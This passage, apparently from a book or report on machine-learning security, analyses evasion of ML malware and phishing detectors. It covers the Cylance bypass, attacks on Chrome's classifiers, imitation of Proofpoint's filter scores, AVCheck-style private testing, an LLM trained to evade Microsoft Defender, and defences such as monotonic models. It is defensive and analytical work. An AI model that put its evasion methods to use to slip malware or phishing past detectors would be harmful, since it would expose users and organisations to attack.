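Before the fix appeared, Permeh and Ashkenazy disagreed about how hard it would be. Permeh told Vice that retraining would not take long once he knew the details. Ashkenazy expected that Cylance could quickly block the particular text, but that an attacker would easily get around this. He thought the company would have to rely much less on text, retrain the model and test it thoroughly to fix the bias. He added that if the bias existed to prevent false alarms about games, removing it might bring those false alarms back.

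Malcolm Harkins, once Cylance's chief security and trust officer, told ReversingLabs (2025) that the response team worked on the problem for months, and that BlackBerry used significant resources and lost some customers' trust and some renewals. Harkins had left before the bypass. He now works for HiddenLayer, a company that members of the response team founded to sell protection for AI models, so he has an interest in describing the damage as serious. His account is compatible with Cylance's, since the company could have released a first patch in days and kept working on the model for months.

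On 7 September the researchers presented their work at a conference in Sydney and added an update to their article. They wrote that the bypass still worked on the home edition, Cylance Smart Antivirus. Cylance had told them it had fixed the enterprise edition, but they had no access to that version and asked readers to check.

The delay shows a limit to the argument that one patch repairs every copy in a monoculture. Cylance could update its products automatically, but seven weeks after publication one edition apparently still had the flaw that the company said it had removed from another. Home users were also less likely than companies to have other protections, such as a mail server filter.

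### Disputes over disclosure

Security researchers usually tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public, so that the maker can prepare a patch. Ashkenazy and Zini went to Vice and published their article without telling Cylance first. Zini told SecurityWeek that they considered their discovery a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that advance notice was less common for bypasses. They withheld the name of the game and the text, and after publication they gave Cylance the details it needed for a fix.

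Loeb called this "completely irresponsible" and thought that Skylight had gained attention but hurt its credibility. The criticism has some merit, because attackers could learn from the article what kind of text to look for and how the researchers had found it. A skilled attacker might have reproduced the bypass before Cylance finished its patch.

The September update is harder to defend, because in it the researchers published the name of the game and the text itself while reporting that the home edition was still vulnerable. This exposed anyone still relying on that edition to attackers who could not have found the text themselves.

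Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) point out in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* that academic machine-learning researchers often publish attacks without warning anyone. Many of these attacks concern a general training method, which has no owner to notify. Spring and colleagues predicted that this custom would conflict with security specialists' practice once researchers found flaws in widely distributed products. The Cylance case had an obvious company to notify, so the academic custom is a poor excuse.

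The same paper explains that it matters whether a flaw counts as a vulnerability because many organisations decide what to repair by consulting Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each listed flaw a number. CERT's note on Cylance has no CVE number, so an administrator whose software checked only for numbered flaws would have received no warning about this one.

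### Whether the bypass was universal

Cylance accepted that it had a vulnerability but denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past "one of the anti-malware components" of the product in certain circumstances. Cylance was therefore making separate claims about how many files could pass and about the rest of the product.

A universal bypass needs to work on almost all malicious items. The researchers' rate of 88.5% comes close, although the bypass failed on 44 of their 384 files. At Cylance's figure of 50%, "universal" would be an exaggeration, but an attacker could still add the same text to one program after another without studying any of them.

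The second claim depends on what the other components did. Permeh told Vice that the product also used signatures and expert rules, but that the model's classification took precedence. Ashkenazy and Zini ran altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance, which did not stop them. However, their article does not record which optional protections they had switched on. Integrity360's *BlackBerry Cylance Resolution on Bypass Disclosure* passed on Cylance's advice that customers should set two of these, memory protection and script control, to block attacks. A customer who had already done so may have been better protected than the test suggests, but only against malware that used memory or scripts in ways those protections could detect.

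### One design or all learned detectors

Cylance treated the problem as a flaw in its own model that better features and checks could correct. CERT agreed that the attack relied on particular text and unusual design choices, but considered it an example of a common weakness in machine learning. It expected the patch to stop the researchers' text from working and make similar bypasses harder to find, but thought the remaining features would "almost certainly" still let attackers manipulate the score. It also thought the researchers' method would probably reveal similar features in other companies' products.

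There is good evidence that this bypass depended heavily on Cylance's design. The detector gave great weight to text, which is easy to add, and let the model overrule its other detection methods. Adding text left the malicious code unchanged, so a conventional signature for that code would still have matched. Similar padding had almost no effect on MalConv, another neural network.

The researchers tested only Cylance's product. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that they chose it because it was easy to get, well known and relied almost entirely on AI. They had also tried to get CrowdStrike's product but found it harder to obtain. He thought products from Symantec and Trend Micro were safe from this approach because they gave AI less weight. He suspected that Deep Instinct and Endgame might be vulnerable, though probably to a different bypass.

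CERT's broader conclusion rested partly on an analogy between Cylance's neural network and those that researchers had fooled in facial recognition and self-driving cars. But CERT acknowledged that it knew of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files would make such deception harder.

Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who helped write the note, also co-wrote *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* with two others. By then CERT had published another note, which covered all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for neural networks. Spring and colleagues wrote that nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent. Several people at CERT thought such problems belonged in a list of general weaknesses instead of a catalogue of individual flaws.

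Cylance could fix this particular bypass, as it said, but CERT was right about the general weakness. Any detector that gives a file credit for harmless-looking content is vulnerable to an attacker who can add such content. The detector's design affects how much effort an evasion takes and how widely it can be reused. Cylance's design choices allowed two people to find, in about a week, an evasion that worked on hundreds of programs.

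Martijn Grooten, editor of the testing organisation Virus Bulletin, told Vice that the result did not surprise him and showed that a product could not rely on AI alone. In Mello's *When machine learning is hacked*, Hyrum Anderson, chief scientist at Endgame, argued that products should use both machine learning and signatures, because signatures are still better at recognising known malware. Endgame was one of the companies Ashkenazy had named as possibly vulnerable. Skylight and CERT also recommended combining methods, though this would reduce the savings in updates and computing power that had made Cylance's product attractive.

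### Harm and criminal use

Several things limited the harm. The researchers kept the text secret until September, by which time Cylance said it had patched the enterprise edition. The bypass affected only one company's customers. A criminal still had to get a file onto each machine, often past an email filter made by another company.

No public record shows that criminals used the bypass. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels the case an "exercise", according to the copy of its entry in PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*. The lack of a public record is weak evidence that no criminal used the bypass, since a file that evades the detector raises no alarm. A victim who later discovered the infection might not have known why the antivirus program missed it.

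Some later accounts make the case sound like a criminal attack. HiddenLayer's website says "attackers" exploited Cylance's model, which let them produce files able to "infect every Cylance customer", but it names no attackers or victims. Chris Sestito, a HiddenLayer founder who led the response at Cylance, told the podcast Sales Bluebird that the model "was attacked". Both accounts almost certainly refer to Skylight's research, which Harkins named as the event that led to HiddenLayer's founding.

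Criminals did use the general idea soon afterwards. Trend Micro's *Trickbot, Emotet Use Text About Trump to Evade Detection* (2020) describes samples of two widespread kinds of malware that contained text from news articles about Donald Trump. The Trickbot samples used reports of his impeachment, and the Emotet samples used an article based on an interview. The security researcher Vitali Kremez said the purpose was to get past machine-learning detectors. SC Media's *Coronavirus news being used to sneak malware past AV programs* reports that the criminals had switched to news about the coronavirus by March 2020, and that nobody knew how well the trick worked. Trend Micro does not connect the trick with the Cylance bypass.

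### The product after 2019

BlackBerry still promised in a 2021 sales document, *Replacing Legacy AV*, that the product's models "thwart attacker attempts to evade detection".

In December 2024 BlackBerry agreed to sell the Cylance business to the security company Arctic Wolf for $160 million in cash and 5.5 million shares of undisclosed value (SiliconANGLE, *Arctic Wolf acquires BlackBerry’s Cylance endpoint security unit for $160M+*, 2024). The cash was less than an eighth of what BlackBerry had paid. Harkins's remark about lost renewals suggests that the bypass did some commercial damage, but the sale came more than five years later in a crowded market, and the bypass alone cannot explain a fall of that size.

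Arctic Wolf (2025) announced the completion of the sale on 3 February 2025. Security MEA's *Arctic Wolf Completes Acquisition of Cylance Assets* reports that the company launched Aurora Endpoint Security at the same time. The 2019 results describe a model that Cylance changed within days, so they do not show how well the current product resists evasion.

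## Why holding a copy of the detector helps the attacker

Ashkenazy and Zini defeated Cylance's detector in about a week, partly because they had bought a copy and could experiment on it unobserved. When a vendor installs a detector on customers' machines, attackers can study it offline, testing a copy or taking it apart where the operator cannot see the attempts. One such detector, in Google's Chrome browser, had more than a billion users.

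### Tries, alarms and internals

An attacker with a copy of the detector can test malicious files against it on their own computer, where nobody else can limit the number of tries. Failed tests there don't alert anyone, whereas when an attack on a real company fails, its administrators may notice, and the vendor may obtain the malicious file and write a signature for it. The attacker can also examine the features, weights and threshold behind each verdict.

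An attacker may have some of these advantages without the others, depending on what kind of access the detector allows.

| What the attacker can use | Number of tries | Risk of alarm | Internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| An installed copy, disconnected from the internet | Unlimited | None | Visible, with effort |
| An installed copy that consults the vendor's servers | As many as the vendor tolerates | Some | Visible for the local part only |
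| A server that returns a score | As many as the operator tolerates | Some | Hidden, but the scores give clues |
| A server that returns only a verdict | As many as the operator tolerates | Some | Hidden |
| A criminal testing service | As many as the attacker pays for | None, if the service keeps files private | Hidden |

Disconnecting the test machine keeps the attempts secret but makes the test less realistic. For example, an attacker who tests Microsoft's Defender without its cloud service may find a file that passes on the test machine but is detected on a customer's machine.

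### The arithmetic of private testing

Suppose each of an attacker's attempts independently has a 1% chance of passing a detector. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 95% for 300 attempts.

| Share of attempts stopped | Tries for a 50% chance of one success | Tries for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 29 |
| 99% | 69 | 299 |
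| 99.9% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 99.99% | 6,932 | 29,956 |

If a detector misses a tenth as many attempts, the attacker needs about ten times as many to get one through. That is a serious obstacle if a person must prepare each attempt by hand, but not if software can produce and test them. At ten seconds each, 300 tests take 50 minutes and 30,000 take about three and a half days.

The same detector protects much better against an attacker who has no copy and must test attacks on the victim's system. The attacker's chance of success is 1% if administrators lock them out after one failure, and less than 10% if administrators react only after ten.

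When all customers run the same detector, an attacker who finds a file that evades a private copy can use that file against all of them. Suppose a million customers use the detector, and an attacker sends each of them a different, untested file. If the detector misses 1% of these files, about 10,000 get through and the other 990,000 set off alarms. If the attacker first tests 300 files in private and finds one that passes, that file will pass on all million machines without setting off an alarm. If every machine had a different detector, the attacker would need about 300 tests for each, or 300 million in total, unless files that evaded one detector also evaded others.

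### What the independence assumption hides

Attempts by the same attacker are rarely independent. Suppose the detector always recognises half of malicious programs, however they are disguised, and misses 2% of attempts with the other half. It stops 99% of attempts overall, but an attacker with one program has only about a 50% chance of success after 300 tries, and further tries barely improve it. In the extreme case, one program in a hundred always passes and the rest never do, so repeated testing does not help the attacker.

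The assumption can also understate the attacker's ability, because it treats every attempt as a blind guess. An attacker who sees a file's score fall from 0.95 to 0.80 after a change knows to try more changes of that kind. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer learned from test messages in this way, although the filter returned only verdicts, not scores.

The 99% figure may be misleading if it comes from tests on ordinary malware. The rate for files altered to evade the product may be far lower, as it was for Cylance.

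A file that evades the attacker's copy of the detector is certain to evade customers' copies only while they run the same version with the same settings. Vendors continually release new signatures and models, so the attacker has to finish testing and deliver the file before an update happens to catch it. The speed of offline study therefore matters as well as its cost.

### Chrome's scoring rules

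Chrome's phishing filter offers the best evidence on these questions, because researchers have studied it repeatedly since 2016. The browser first compares a page's address with a blocklist of known phishing sites. If the address is not listed, the filter examines the page using the 2,130 weighted rules and the 0.5 threshold described earlier. Google's engineers had argued that a phisher could not disguise a page from the filter while keeping it convincing to people, so attacks would be limited or difficult.

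Liang, Su and colleagues at Renmin University of China tested that belief in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion*. The filter runs on the user's machine, so they could extract all the rules and their weights from Chromium, the open-source version of Chrome. Google had stored the features as hashes to hide what the rules checked for. Nobody can directly reverse a hash, but anyone can guess a word, compute its hash and see whether the result is in the model. The researchers identified 815 of the 1,009 different features used in the rules, and no single search took much more than 16 hours.

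With those features they could read 1,807 of the rules (84.8%) completely and another 196 partly. They could not read the remaining 127 at all.

The researchers then altered 100 recent phishing pages in two ways, adding features that counted in a page's favour or removing ones that counted against it. Either method got all 100 pages past the filter, and many pages needed only one addition. The altered pages opened normally in the current version of Chrome, so the test covered the real product as well as the researchers' reconstruction.

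One of the pages imitated Chase Bank's login page, and the filter had given it a 99.86% probability of being phishing. Six additions reduced this to 27.84%. In log-odds, the score fell from about 6.6 to −1.0, an average of about 1.25 per addition. Chrome's rules were more complicated than the linear detector in the earlier example, but adding harmless-looking content defeated them in much the same way.

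Knowing the rules also let the researchers rank them by weight and reuse the strongest as candidates for every page. This comes close to a universal bypass, although different pages needed different numbers of additions.

### How much the internals mattered

In the attack on Chrome's rules, the attackers could see the detector's internals and also test against it privately without limit, so it is unclear from that attack which advantage mattered more. Lei and colleagues later separated the two by simulating an attacker with three levels of knowledge. At the highest level, the attacker knew almost all the rules and weights; at the next, the rules but not the weights; and at the lowest, neither, but the attacker could submit unlimited pages and see each score. All the attacks succeeded at every level.

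Sight of the internals was therefore a convenience. The attacker could do without it by making more tries, provided each try returned a score.

The result at the middle level also casts doubt on whether frequent retraining protects the filter. Lei and colleagues note that Google retrained it daily and sent users the new weights. These updates would not have stopped an attacker who did not rely on the weights.

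But the experiment depended on visible scores. Lei and colleagues could not run the full attack on any of the several other phishing detectors they examined, because the tools were either unavailable or did not show a score. An attacker learns much less from each try when a detector returns only "harmless" or "malicious", so the number of tries may then matter a great deal.

### Chrome's image classifier

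Liang and colleagues had suggested deep learning as a remedy. They reasoned that a neural network has so many connections, in the millions, that even someone who had the whole model could not work out which changes to a page would alter its classification.

Google later added a neural network to Chrome, and several of the same researchers tested it. The new classifier takes a screenshot of the page, shrinks it to 48 by 48 pixels, enlarges it again and passes it through 55 hidden layers. It produces one score for "harmless" and 18 others, which probably correspond to frequently imitated companies such as Microsoft and Netflix. If one of those 18 exceeds its own threshold, Chrome treats the page as possible phishing.

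In *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023), Miao, Feng and colleagues extracted an image classifier that detects phishing pages. They rebuilt the model, which took up about three megabytes, in a form that let them calculate gradients. The gradients showed which pixels to change, so the researchers did not need to understand the complex network. They slightly altered the appearance of 135 real phishing pages that the classifier had detected, and all 135 then passed.

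An altered page took 10.7 minutes to prepare on average, using an ordinary processor without a graphics chip. This is much slower than Lei and colleagues' attack on the older filter, but still little time for a phisher who can send the same page to thousands of people.

The changes were hard to see. Miao and colleagues showed original and altered pages to 23 computer science students and asked them to point out anything abnormal. The students correctly located changes in 34% of the altered pages they judged, but also reported changes in 33% of the originals.

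Twenty of the 135 pages also had to get past the rule-based filter, and the technique from 2016 still worked on it. Google had added a second detector, but both were on the user's machine, where an attacker could study them together.

This test was less realistic than the one in 2016. The researchers kept their pages on a local server so that criminals could not copy them. Chrome does not classify local pages, so the researchers switched off that exception in their own build of Chromium. The experiment used the real classifier but did not include whatever Google's servers might have done after a report from a user's browser.

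Miao and colleagues also retrained the classifier on 50 of the altered pages, and it then caught all 85 of the others. This shows that an update can defeat a particular method of alteration. But an attacker who obtained the retrained model could calculate new changes, and the experiment did not test how well the model would resist them.

### How good the filter was without evasion

If a detector catches few attacks, little protection is lost when attackers learn to evade it. In *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing*, Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues (2024) followed Chrome's filter for three years and found that it detected only 14% of phishing sites. In one test of 300 sites, about a third never reached the classifier, often because the model failed to load. A phisher would usually have got past this part of Chrome's protection without studying it.

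Liang and colleagues worried that a page that evades Chrome's filter might also stay hidden from other browsers. When the filter catches a page, it reports the page to Google, which can add it to a blocklist that Firefox and Safari also use.

In May 2020 this hardly mattered, because the filter added almost nothing to the list. Pourmohamad and colleagues created harmless imitations of phishing sites and visited them with Chrome. Of the 175 sites that nobody reported by hand, Google blocked one on desktop computers. It blocked 310 of the 315 that the researchers reported.

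By April 2023, detection on one user's machine could help protect other users, so evading the filter had become more valuable to a phisher. Without any manual report, Google blocked 10% of ordinary phishing login pages within an hour and 51% within a week. It blocked only four of 70 sites that used cloaking, which means showing a harmless page to visitors who look like security scanners. It blocked none of the 70 sites whose opening page had no login form.

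Access to the code also helped defenders. Pourmohamad and colleagues found these weaknesses because they could inspect the browser. They reported them to Google in February 2021, and Google agreed with the findings and said it was working on improvements.

### What Chrome uses now

In May 2025 Google added a language model to Chrome's defences. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) explains that when a page showed certain suspicious behaviour, the browser ran Gemini Nano, a small model on the user's machine. The model extracted signals from the page, such as its apparent purpose. Chrome sent these to Google's Safe Browsing servers, which combined them with other information and made the final decision.

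Google had good reasons to put the model on the device. The average malicious site lasted less than ten minutes, so Google's own scanners might never visit it. Some sites also show scanners a different version than they show victims, and a model in the browser runs on the victim's version.

An attacker could study the local model but not the servers that made the decision, so holding a copy was less useful than it had been with the older filters. The copy could still have helped the attacker find pages that gave the servers misleading signals, and Google said it was already looking into such attacks.

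This arrangement lasted about 17 months. On 20 October 2026, Google announced that it had moved its Gemini-based scam detection from the device to its servers (Rijo, 2026, *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users*). The change applies to Enhanced Protection, an optional setting that more than a billion users had switched on by 2025. It reduces those users' privacy, because Chrome can now send the pages they visit to Google (Gangwar, 2026, *Chrome can now share your clipboard data with Google servers*).

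Users' machines may still hold a language model. According to *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, by the security company TrendAI, Chrome installs a 4.27-gigabyte AI model on suitable desktop computers without asking. An attacker can examine that copy, but it does not directly show how Google's servers judge a page. The October announcement concerned only Chrome's optional protection setting, whereas the older classifiers were part of the default setting, Standard Protection, in 2023.

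Phishers can still test a page by opening it in Chrome and waiting for a warning, but doing so now shows the page to Google. They may also learn slightly more from each test, because the October update added a milder warning for "suspicious" pages alongside the full red screen for "dangerous" ones. If a phisher changed a page and got the milder warning instead of the red screen, they would know that the change had helped.

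### Proofpoint's published scores

An attacker can learn a lot about a detector that runs on its operator's servers if the attacker can see its scores. In 2019 the security researchers Will Pearce and Nick Landers demonstrated this with an email filter made by the email security company Proofpoint. Customers did not have a copy of the model, but the filter wrote its scores into email headers, the technical lines that mail programs normally hide.

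Pearce and Landers collected these scores and used them to train an imitation of Proofpoint's filter. They could then study the imitation without sending the real filter any more messages until they were ready. They learned from it which content raised or lowered a score, and used this to write emails that the real filter rated favourably.

They had in effect copied a detector that the company had kept private. Operators may find such copying hard to notice, because only one stage involves their servers, and it can consist of ordinary, harmless emails. But the copy is imperfect, so some evasions that work on it will fail on the original.

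Unlike the Cylance bypass, the problem has an entry in the CVE catalogue, CVE-2019-20634. The entry gives no success rate, so readers cannot use it to compare the imitation with researchers' complete success against Chrome. It shows that keeping a model on a server protects its internals only if its answers reveal little about them.

### Criminal testing in bulk

Criminals often want to know whether a file will get past many different antivirus products. They could upload it to VirusTotal, but VirusTotal shares samples with security companies, which would then have the malware. They could instead test the file privately, but installing and updating dozens of products is laborious.

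AVCheck's paying customers could upload a file and see which antivirus products detected it, without the file going to the products' makers. Dutch police described it as one of the largest services of its kind. US authorities seized its web domain on 27 May 2025 in an operation with the Netherlands and Finland. The US Department of Justice said that criminals combined such testing with "crypting" services, which disguise malware from antivirus programs.

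AVCheck shows that criminals, and not only researchers, consider private testing worth paying for. It also fits the argument of "Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients", because its customers did not need to see inside a detector or do any mathematics. They could alter a file, test it in secret and repeat until it passed.

Bulk testing weakens the protection that comes from customers using different products. An attacker can check a file against every likely product before using it, then choose victims whose product misses it. If ten detectors each miss an unrelated 1% of files, a file has almost a 10% chance of passing at least one of them. Diversity still limits the damage, since the other nine detectors will catch the file, but the attacker no longer has to find the vulnerable customers by trial and error.

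The seizure shut down a convenient service, but it did not remove the copies of the products that such services depend on. A criminal group with enough skill can still install the products itself, and competing services can sell the same tests.

### What offline study costs now

Language models have made it easier to produce malware variants and reverse-engineer detectors. In 2025 Kyle Avery of Outflank, a company that tests organisations' defences by attacking them, trained a model to write malware that evades Microsoft Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's security product for organisations. Windows Central's *AI-powered malware eludes Microsoft Defender's security checks 8% of the time*, citing Avery's interview with Dark Reading, reports that the training cost between $1,500 and $1,600. Avery spent about three months on the work.

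The finished model succeeded in about 8% of attempts, compared with less than 1% for Anthropic's Claude and about 1.1% for DeepSeek's R1, both general-purpose models.

An 8% success rate is ample for an attacker who can test privately, though it would be low for one who had only a single attempt. If attempts were independent, 36 would give a 95% chance of at least one success, whereas a 1% success rate would require 299. Training the model also depended on having a copy of Defender, because the model learned from the product's responses in an isolated environment.

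The $1,600 excludes three months of a specialist's time, which is worth far more. But Avery had to do that work only once, and the model could then produce new variants cheaply. The result applies to the version of Defender he tested, and Microsoft may have changed the product since. The comparison with general models is probably out of date, because those models have improved a great deal.

By May 2026 general language models were also speeding up the analysis of detectors' internals. *The Defensive Stack is Exposed* (Elze, 2026) describes tests by the security company TrustedSec on five commercial products that protect office computers and similar devices. The models mapped each product, summarised its parts and compared versions, while people checked the results. Work that had taken skilled analysts weeks now took days, and much the same procedure worked on products from different makers.

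TrustedSec sells security services, so it benefits when companies worry about the products they already have. It tested the products internally without naming them, and Elze gives no hours or error rates for individual products. The claim is plausible, since language models have become much better at analysing other software, but "weeks to days" is a company's estimate of its own productivity. The estimate also measures how quickly analysts came to understand the products, not how often they evaded them.

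If the estimate is roughly right, using different products adds less to an attacker's costs than the earlier example suggested. In that example, an attacker paid $100,000 to find a way past each product. If most of that pays for analysts' time, and a month's work shrinks to a week's, a second product adds only about $25,000. The attacker would still have to study each product separately, even if one procedure worked for all of them.

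Some vendors try to keep their products away from attackers by refusing to sell to researchers or by requiring large orders. Elze considers this ineffective because copies turn up on university download sites, in customer trials and in badly secured online storage. The restrictions do somewhat hinder independent researchers, as Ashkenazy found when he looked for a copy of CrowdStrike's product. A criminal willing to use a stolen copy has more options, so the restrictions may reduce public scrutiny more than they reduce attacks.

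Vendors can use the same language models to find their own weaknesses, and they have the source code and customer data that attackers lack. Elze accepts this but argues that attackers still act faster. An attacker can exploit a weakness within days of finding it, while a vendor has to test a fix and release it in stages, which may take weeks or months.

That delay is realistic for changes to a product's main program or trained model, but less so for signatures and small rule files, which some vendors send out several times a day. A vendor that has seen an evasive file can therefore block that file quickly, even if the underlying weakness takes months to correct. Faster releases also carry a risk of spreading faulty updates, such as the CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024.

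## Ways to protect a detector that every customer shares

### Secrecy and Kerckhoffs's principle

Security engineers distrust the obvious defense of hiding how a detector works from attackers who study it, because it conflicts with an old rule from cryptography. In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the whole system. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can quickly replace it if it leaks.

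The secret in a detector on customers' machines is usually the model itself, rather than a separate key. Every customer has the same model, so anyone who extracts one copy has them all. Researchers got past the hashes that Google and Cylance had used to hide what their models looked for. Elze calls such protection "temporary friction", and language models are shortening the delay it causes.

Moving the decision to a server keeps attackers from getting a copy of the model, but it reduces privacy, speed and offline protection. Microsoft, which runs much of Defender's machine learning in the cloud, argues that attackers must then either skip testing or test where the company can watch them. If they test, Microsoft may be able to react before the real attack starts.

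A server can also keep a record of the files people submit. A detector that uses such a record, known as a stateful defence, can flag a long series of nearly identical files as suspicious. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes a malware detector that used a stateful defence, among other measures, to win the defenders' half of a Microsoft contest. The record would be much less useful in an installed copy of the detector, because an attacker could erase it by reinstalling the product.

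Attackers can adapt by training an imitation of the detector on the server's answers, as Pearce and Landers did with Proofpoint's scores. Hiding the scores may not prevent this. In *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection*, Aqib Rashid and Jose Such simulated an attacker who saw only verdicts. With verdicts on at most 100 files, the attacker could train imitations and use them to evade the original detectors at a high rate. However, these were research models, the attacker knew roughly what features they used, and the experiment altered lists of features without rebuilding working programs. A commercial detector would probably be harder to imitate.

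### Fast updates

When every customer runs the same detector, the vendor can send them all the same signature for an evasive file. The benefit depends on how quickly attackers find another way to evade the detector.

Suppose an attacker needs *d* days to find a bypass, and customers receive a repair *r* days after the attacker first uses it. If the attacker starts looking for another bypass only when the old one fails, they have a working bypass for a fraction *r*/(*r* + *d*) of the time.

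| Time to find a bypass | Time to notice and repair it | Share of time with a working bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 30% |
| 7 days | 6 hours | 3% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 75% |
| 1 day | 6 hours | 20% |

An attacker can do better by finding the next bypass before using the current one. If they can keep doing this, they always have one that works, and faster repairs only make them use up their bypasses sooner.

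The first row roughly matches the Cylance case, in which the researchers needed about a week and the company had begun repairs within three days of publication. But Cylance knew about the flaw because the researchers announced it. A criminal would have kept quiet, and the company might have taken weeks to notice.

Even a quick repair may come too late for the first victims. Microsoft's *How artificial intelligence stopped an Emotet outbreak* (2018) describes an attack on 3 February in which the attackers tried to infect more than a thousand other computers within 30 minutes of reaching the first. According to Microsoft, Defender blocked every attempt because its models detected the new malware immediately. If the malware had evaded those models, an update an hour later would have come too late for all of these computers.

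To stop other files altered in the same way, the vendor has to change the model, usually by training it on evasive examples. Retraining worked when Miao and colleagues tried it on Chrome's image classifier, but they did not test whether an attacker could evade the retrained version after studying it.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, did test such an attacker. From a set of 224,965 Android apps, they trained detectors on those from 2021. They then updated the detectors with 400 newly labelled apps a month until the end of 2024. Each month the simulated attacker examined the latest model and added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious app. When the updates contained no altered apps, the attack evaded most of the ordinary detectors every time.

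Including altered apps in the updates helped some detectors much more than others. The attack's success rate fell from 100% to 26% against DRMD, a detector trained by reinforcement learning, but only to 81% against LightGBM, which uses decision trees. It stayed at 100% against DREBIN, a linear detector. Retraining can therefore make further evasion harder, but a vendor cannot assume that its own model will improve.

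A rule that reaches everyone within minutes can also raise false alarms everywhere just as quickly, as Microsoft's hurried rule about DigiCert certificates did.

### Counting only evidence of malice

The toy detector failed because harmless-looking additions lowered its score. A monotonic detector rules this out. If file *x′* contains every feature of file *x*, then *f*(*x′*) ≥ *f*(*x*). In a linear detector, this means no feature may have a negative weight.

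The password stealer from the earlier example scored 3.5, and ten additions worth −0.5 each lowered its score to −1.5. If the vendor replaces every negative weight with zero, the same additions leave the score at 3.5.

A small company's game installer has no valid publisher's signature (+1.5) and its code is compressed (+2), so with the starting value of −1 it scores 2.5. The original detector also found six harmless-looking items in it, which lowered the score to −0.5 and let the installer pass. The monotonic detector ignores those items, so the score stays at 2.5.

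| Program | Original score | Monotonic score |
|---|---|---|
| Password stealer | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| The same, with ten harmless-looking items | −1.5 | 3.5 |
| Game installer with six harmless-looking items | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| Simpler password stealer, unsigned but not compressed | 1.5 | 1.5 |

With the threshold at 0, the monotonic detector wrongly flags the installer. The vendor could raise the threshold to 3, but then the detector would miss the simpler password stealer. Training a monotonic detector from scratch would give better weights than setting the negative ones to zero, but the detector still could not use evidence that a file is harmless.

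Several groups published versions of this idea in 2018. *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* applied it to neural networks and concluded that an attacker could fool such a network only by removing malicious features. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection*, Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues applied it to logs of what a program does while it runs. Each new line in the log can only raise the score, so a program cannot offset suspicious behaviour by acting harmlessly afterwards.

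Attackers can remove evidence of malice, though this is harder than adding text. In August 2019 the security company Endgame and two partners challenged the public to alter fifty malicious programs so that they evaded three published models and still worked. Two of the models were MalConv and a version of it with non-negative weights. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the organisers had set the thresholds low enough for the models to detect all fifty original files. At those thresholds, both versions of MalConv also flagged more than half of all harmless files.

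Contestants still evaded the models despite this extreme suspicion. MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest* reports that about 70 people registered and 11 evaded at least one model. William Fleshman was the first to score the maximum 150 points, by getting all fifty files past all three models, and another contestant did the same later that day. Some contestants used packers, which compress or encrypt a program's original code. Packing is a likely way to beat a non-negative model because it can hide the patterns that the model uses as evidence.

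A monotonic detector can also fail because of how it measures a file. If one of its features is the proportion of a certain byte, an attacker can reduce that proportion without removing anything, by adding other bytes. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* tested monotonic decision trees that used EMBER's features, which include such proportions, against eight automated attacks on 200 malicious files. At least one attack succeeded for 26.5% of the files, compared with 25% for ordinary trees.

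The same paper proves that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one that uses suitably transformed features. However, the transformed feature could simply be the robust detector's own score, so the proof does not help a vendor find good features.

In the experiments, the researchers chose 40 features that an attacker without the malware's source code would find difficult to reduce. None of the attacks evaded monotonic trees that used these features, but the trees ranked a random malicious file above a random harmless one only 76% of the time. An ordinary random forest with the same features did so about 95% of the time, and the attacks evaded it for only 1.5% of the files. Choosing features that are hard to reduce therefore gave most of the protection while allowing much more accurate ranking, at least against those eight attacks.

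Herzog and colleagues found that the accuracy a detector loses by being monotonic varies between designs. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which combines the share of malware a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Type of detector | Ordinary F1 | Monotonic F1 | Relative loss | Evaded, ordinary | Evaded, monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.5% | 23.6% | 23% | 100% | 0% |
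| Decision trees | 38.1% | 23.9% | 37% | 100% | 0% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5% | 13.1% | 65% | 100% | 0% |
| Their new design | 48.1% | 38.4% | 20% | 96.5% | 0% |

All the F1 scores are low, probably in part because models first trained on apps from 2021 classified apps up to three years newer. The comparison within each row is more useful. The new design, MalSets, loses least, and its monotonic version is about as accurate as the ordinary decision trees.

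MalSets differs from the usual detectors in two ways. It keeps the strongest value for each internal measurement instead of adding up the contributions of all features, so weak signs in a large harmless app do not accumulate into an alarm. It also reads the name of every feature in an app, including names that did not exist when it was trained. Reading every feature matters because a monotonic detector cannot flag a malicious app without also flagging any harmless app that has all the features it can read in the malicious one. This problem affected 32% of the malware when the detector used a fixed list of 10,000 features, and 3% when it could read every feature.

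The zeros in the table are mathematically guaranteed for any attacker who only adds features. Herzog and colleagues did not test attackers who remove malicious features, and they say that removing them without breaking the malware is an open problem. The 2019 contest suggests that this is sometimes easy for Windows programs.

Microsoft has used monotonic models in Defender's cloud service since late 2018. They caught less malware overall than ordinary models, so the company ran both. Soon after the Cylance bypass, Microsoft reported that one monotonic model was blocking otherwise undetected malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Some of the malware these models could detect carried fraudulently obtained publisher's certificates, which an ordinary model may treat as a sign that a file is safe.

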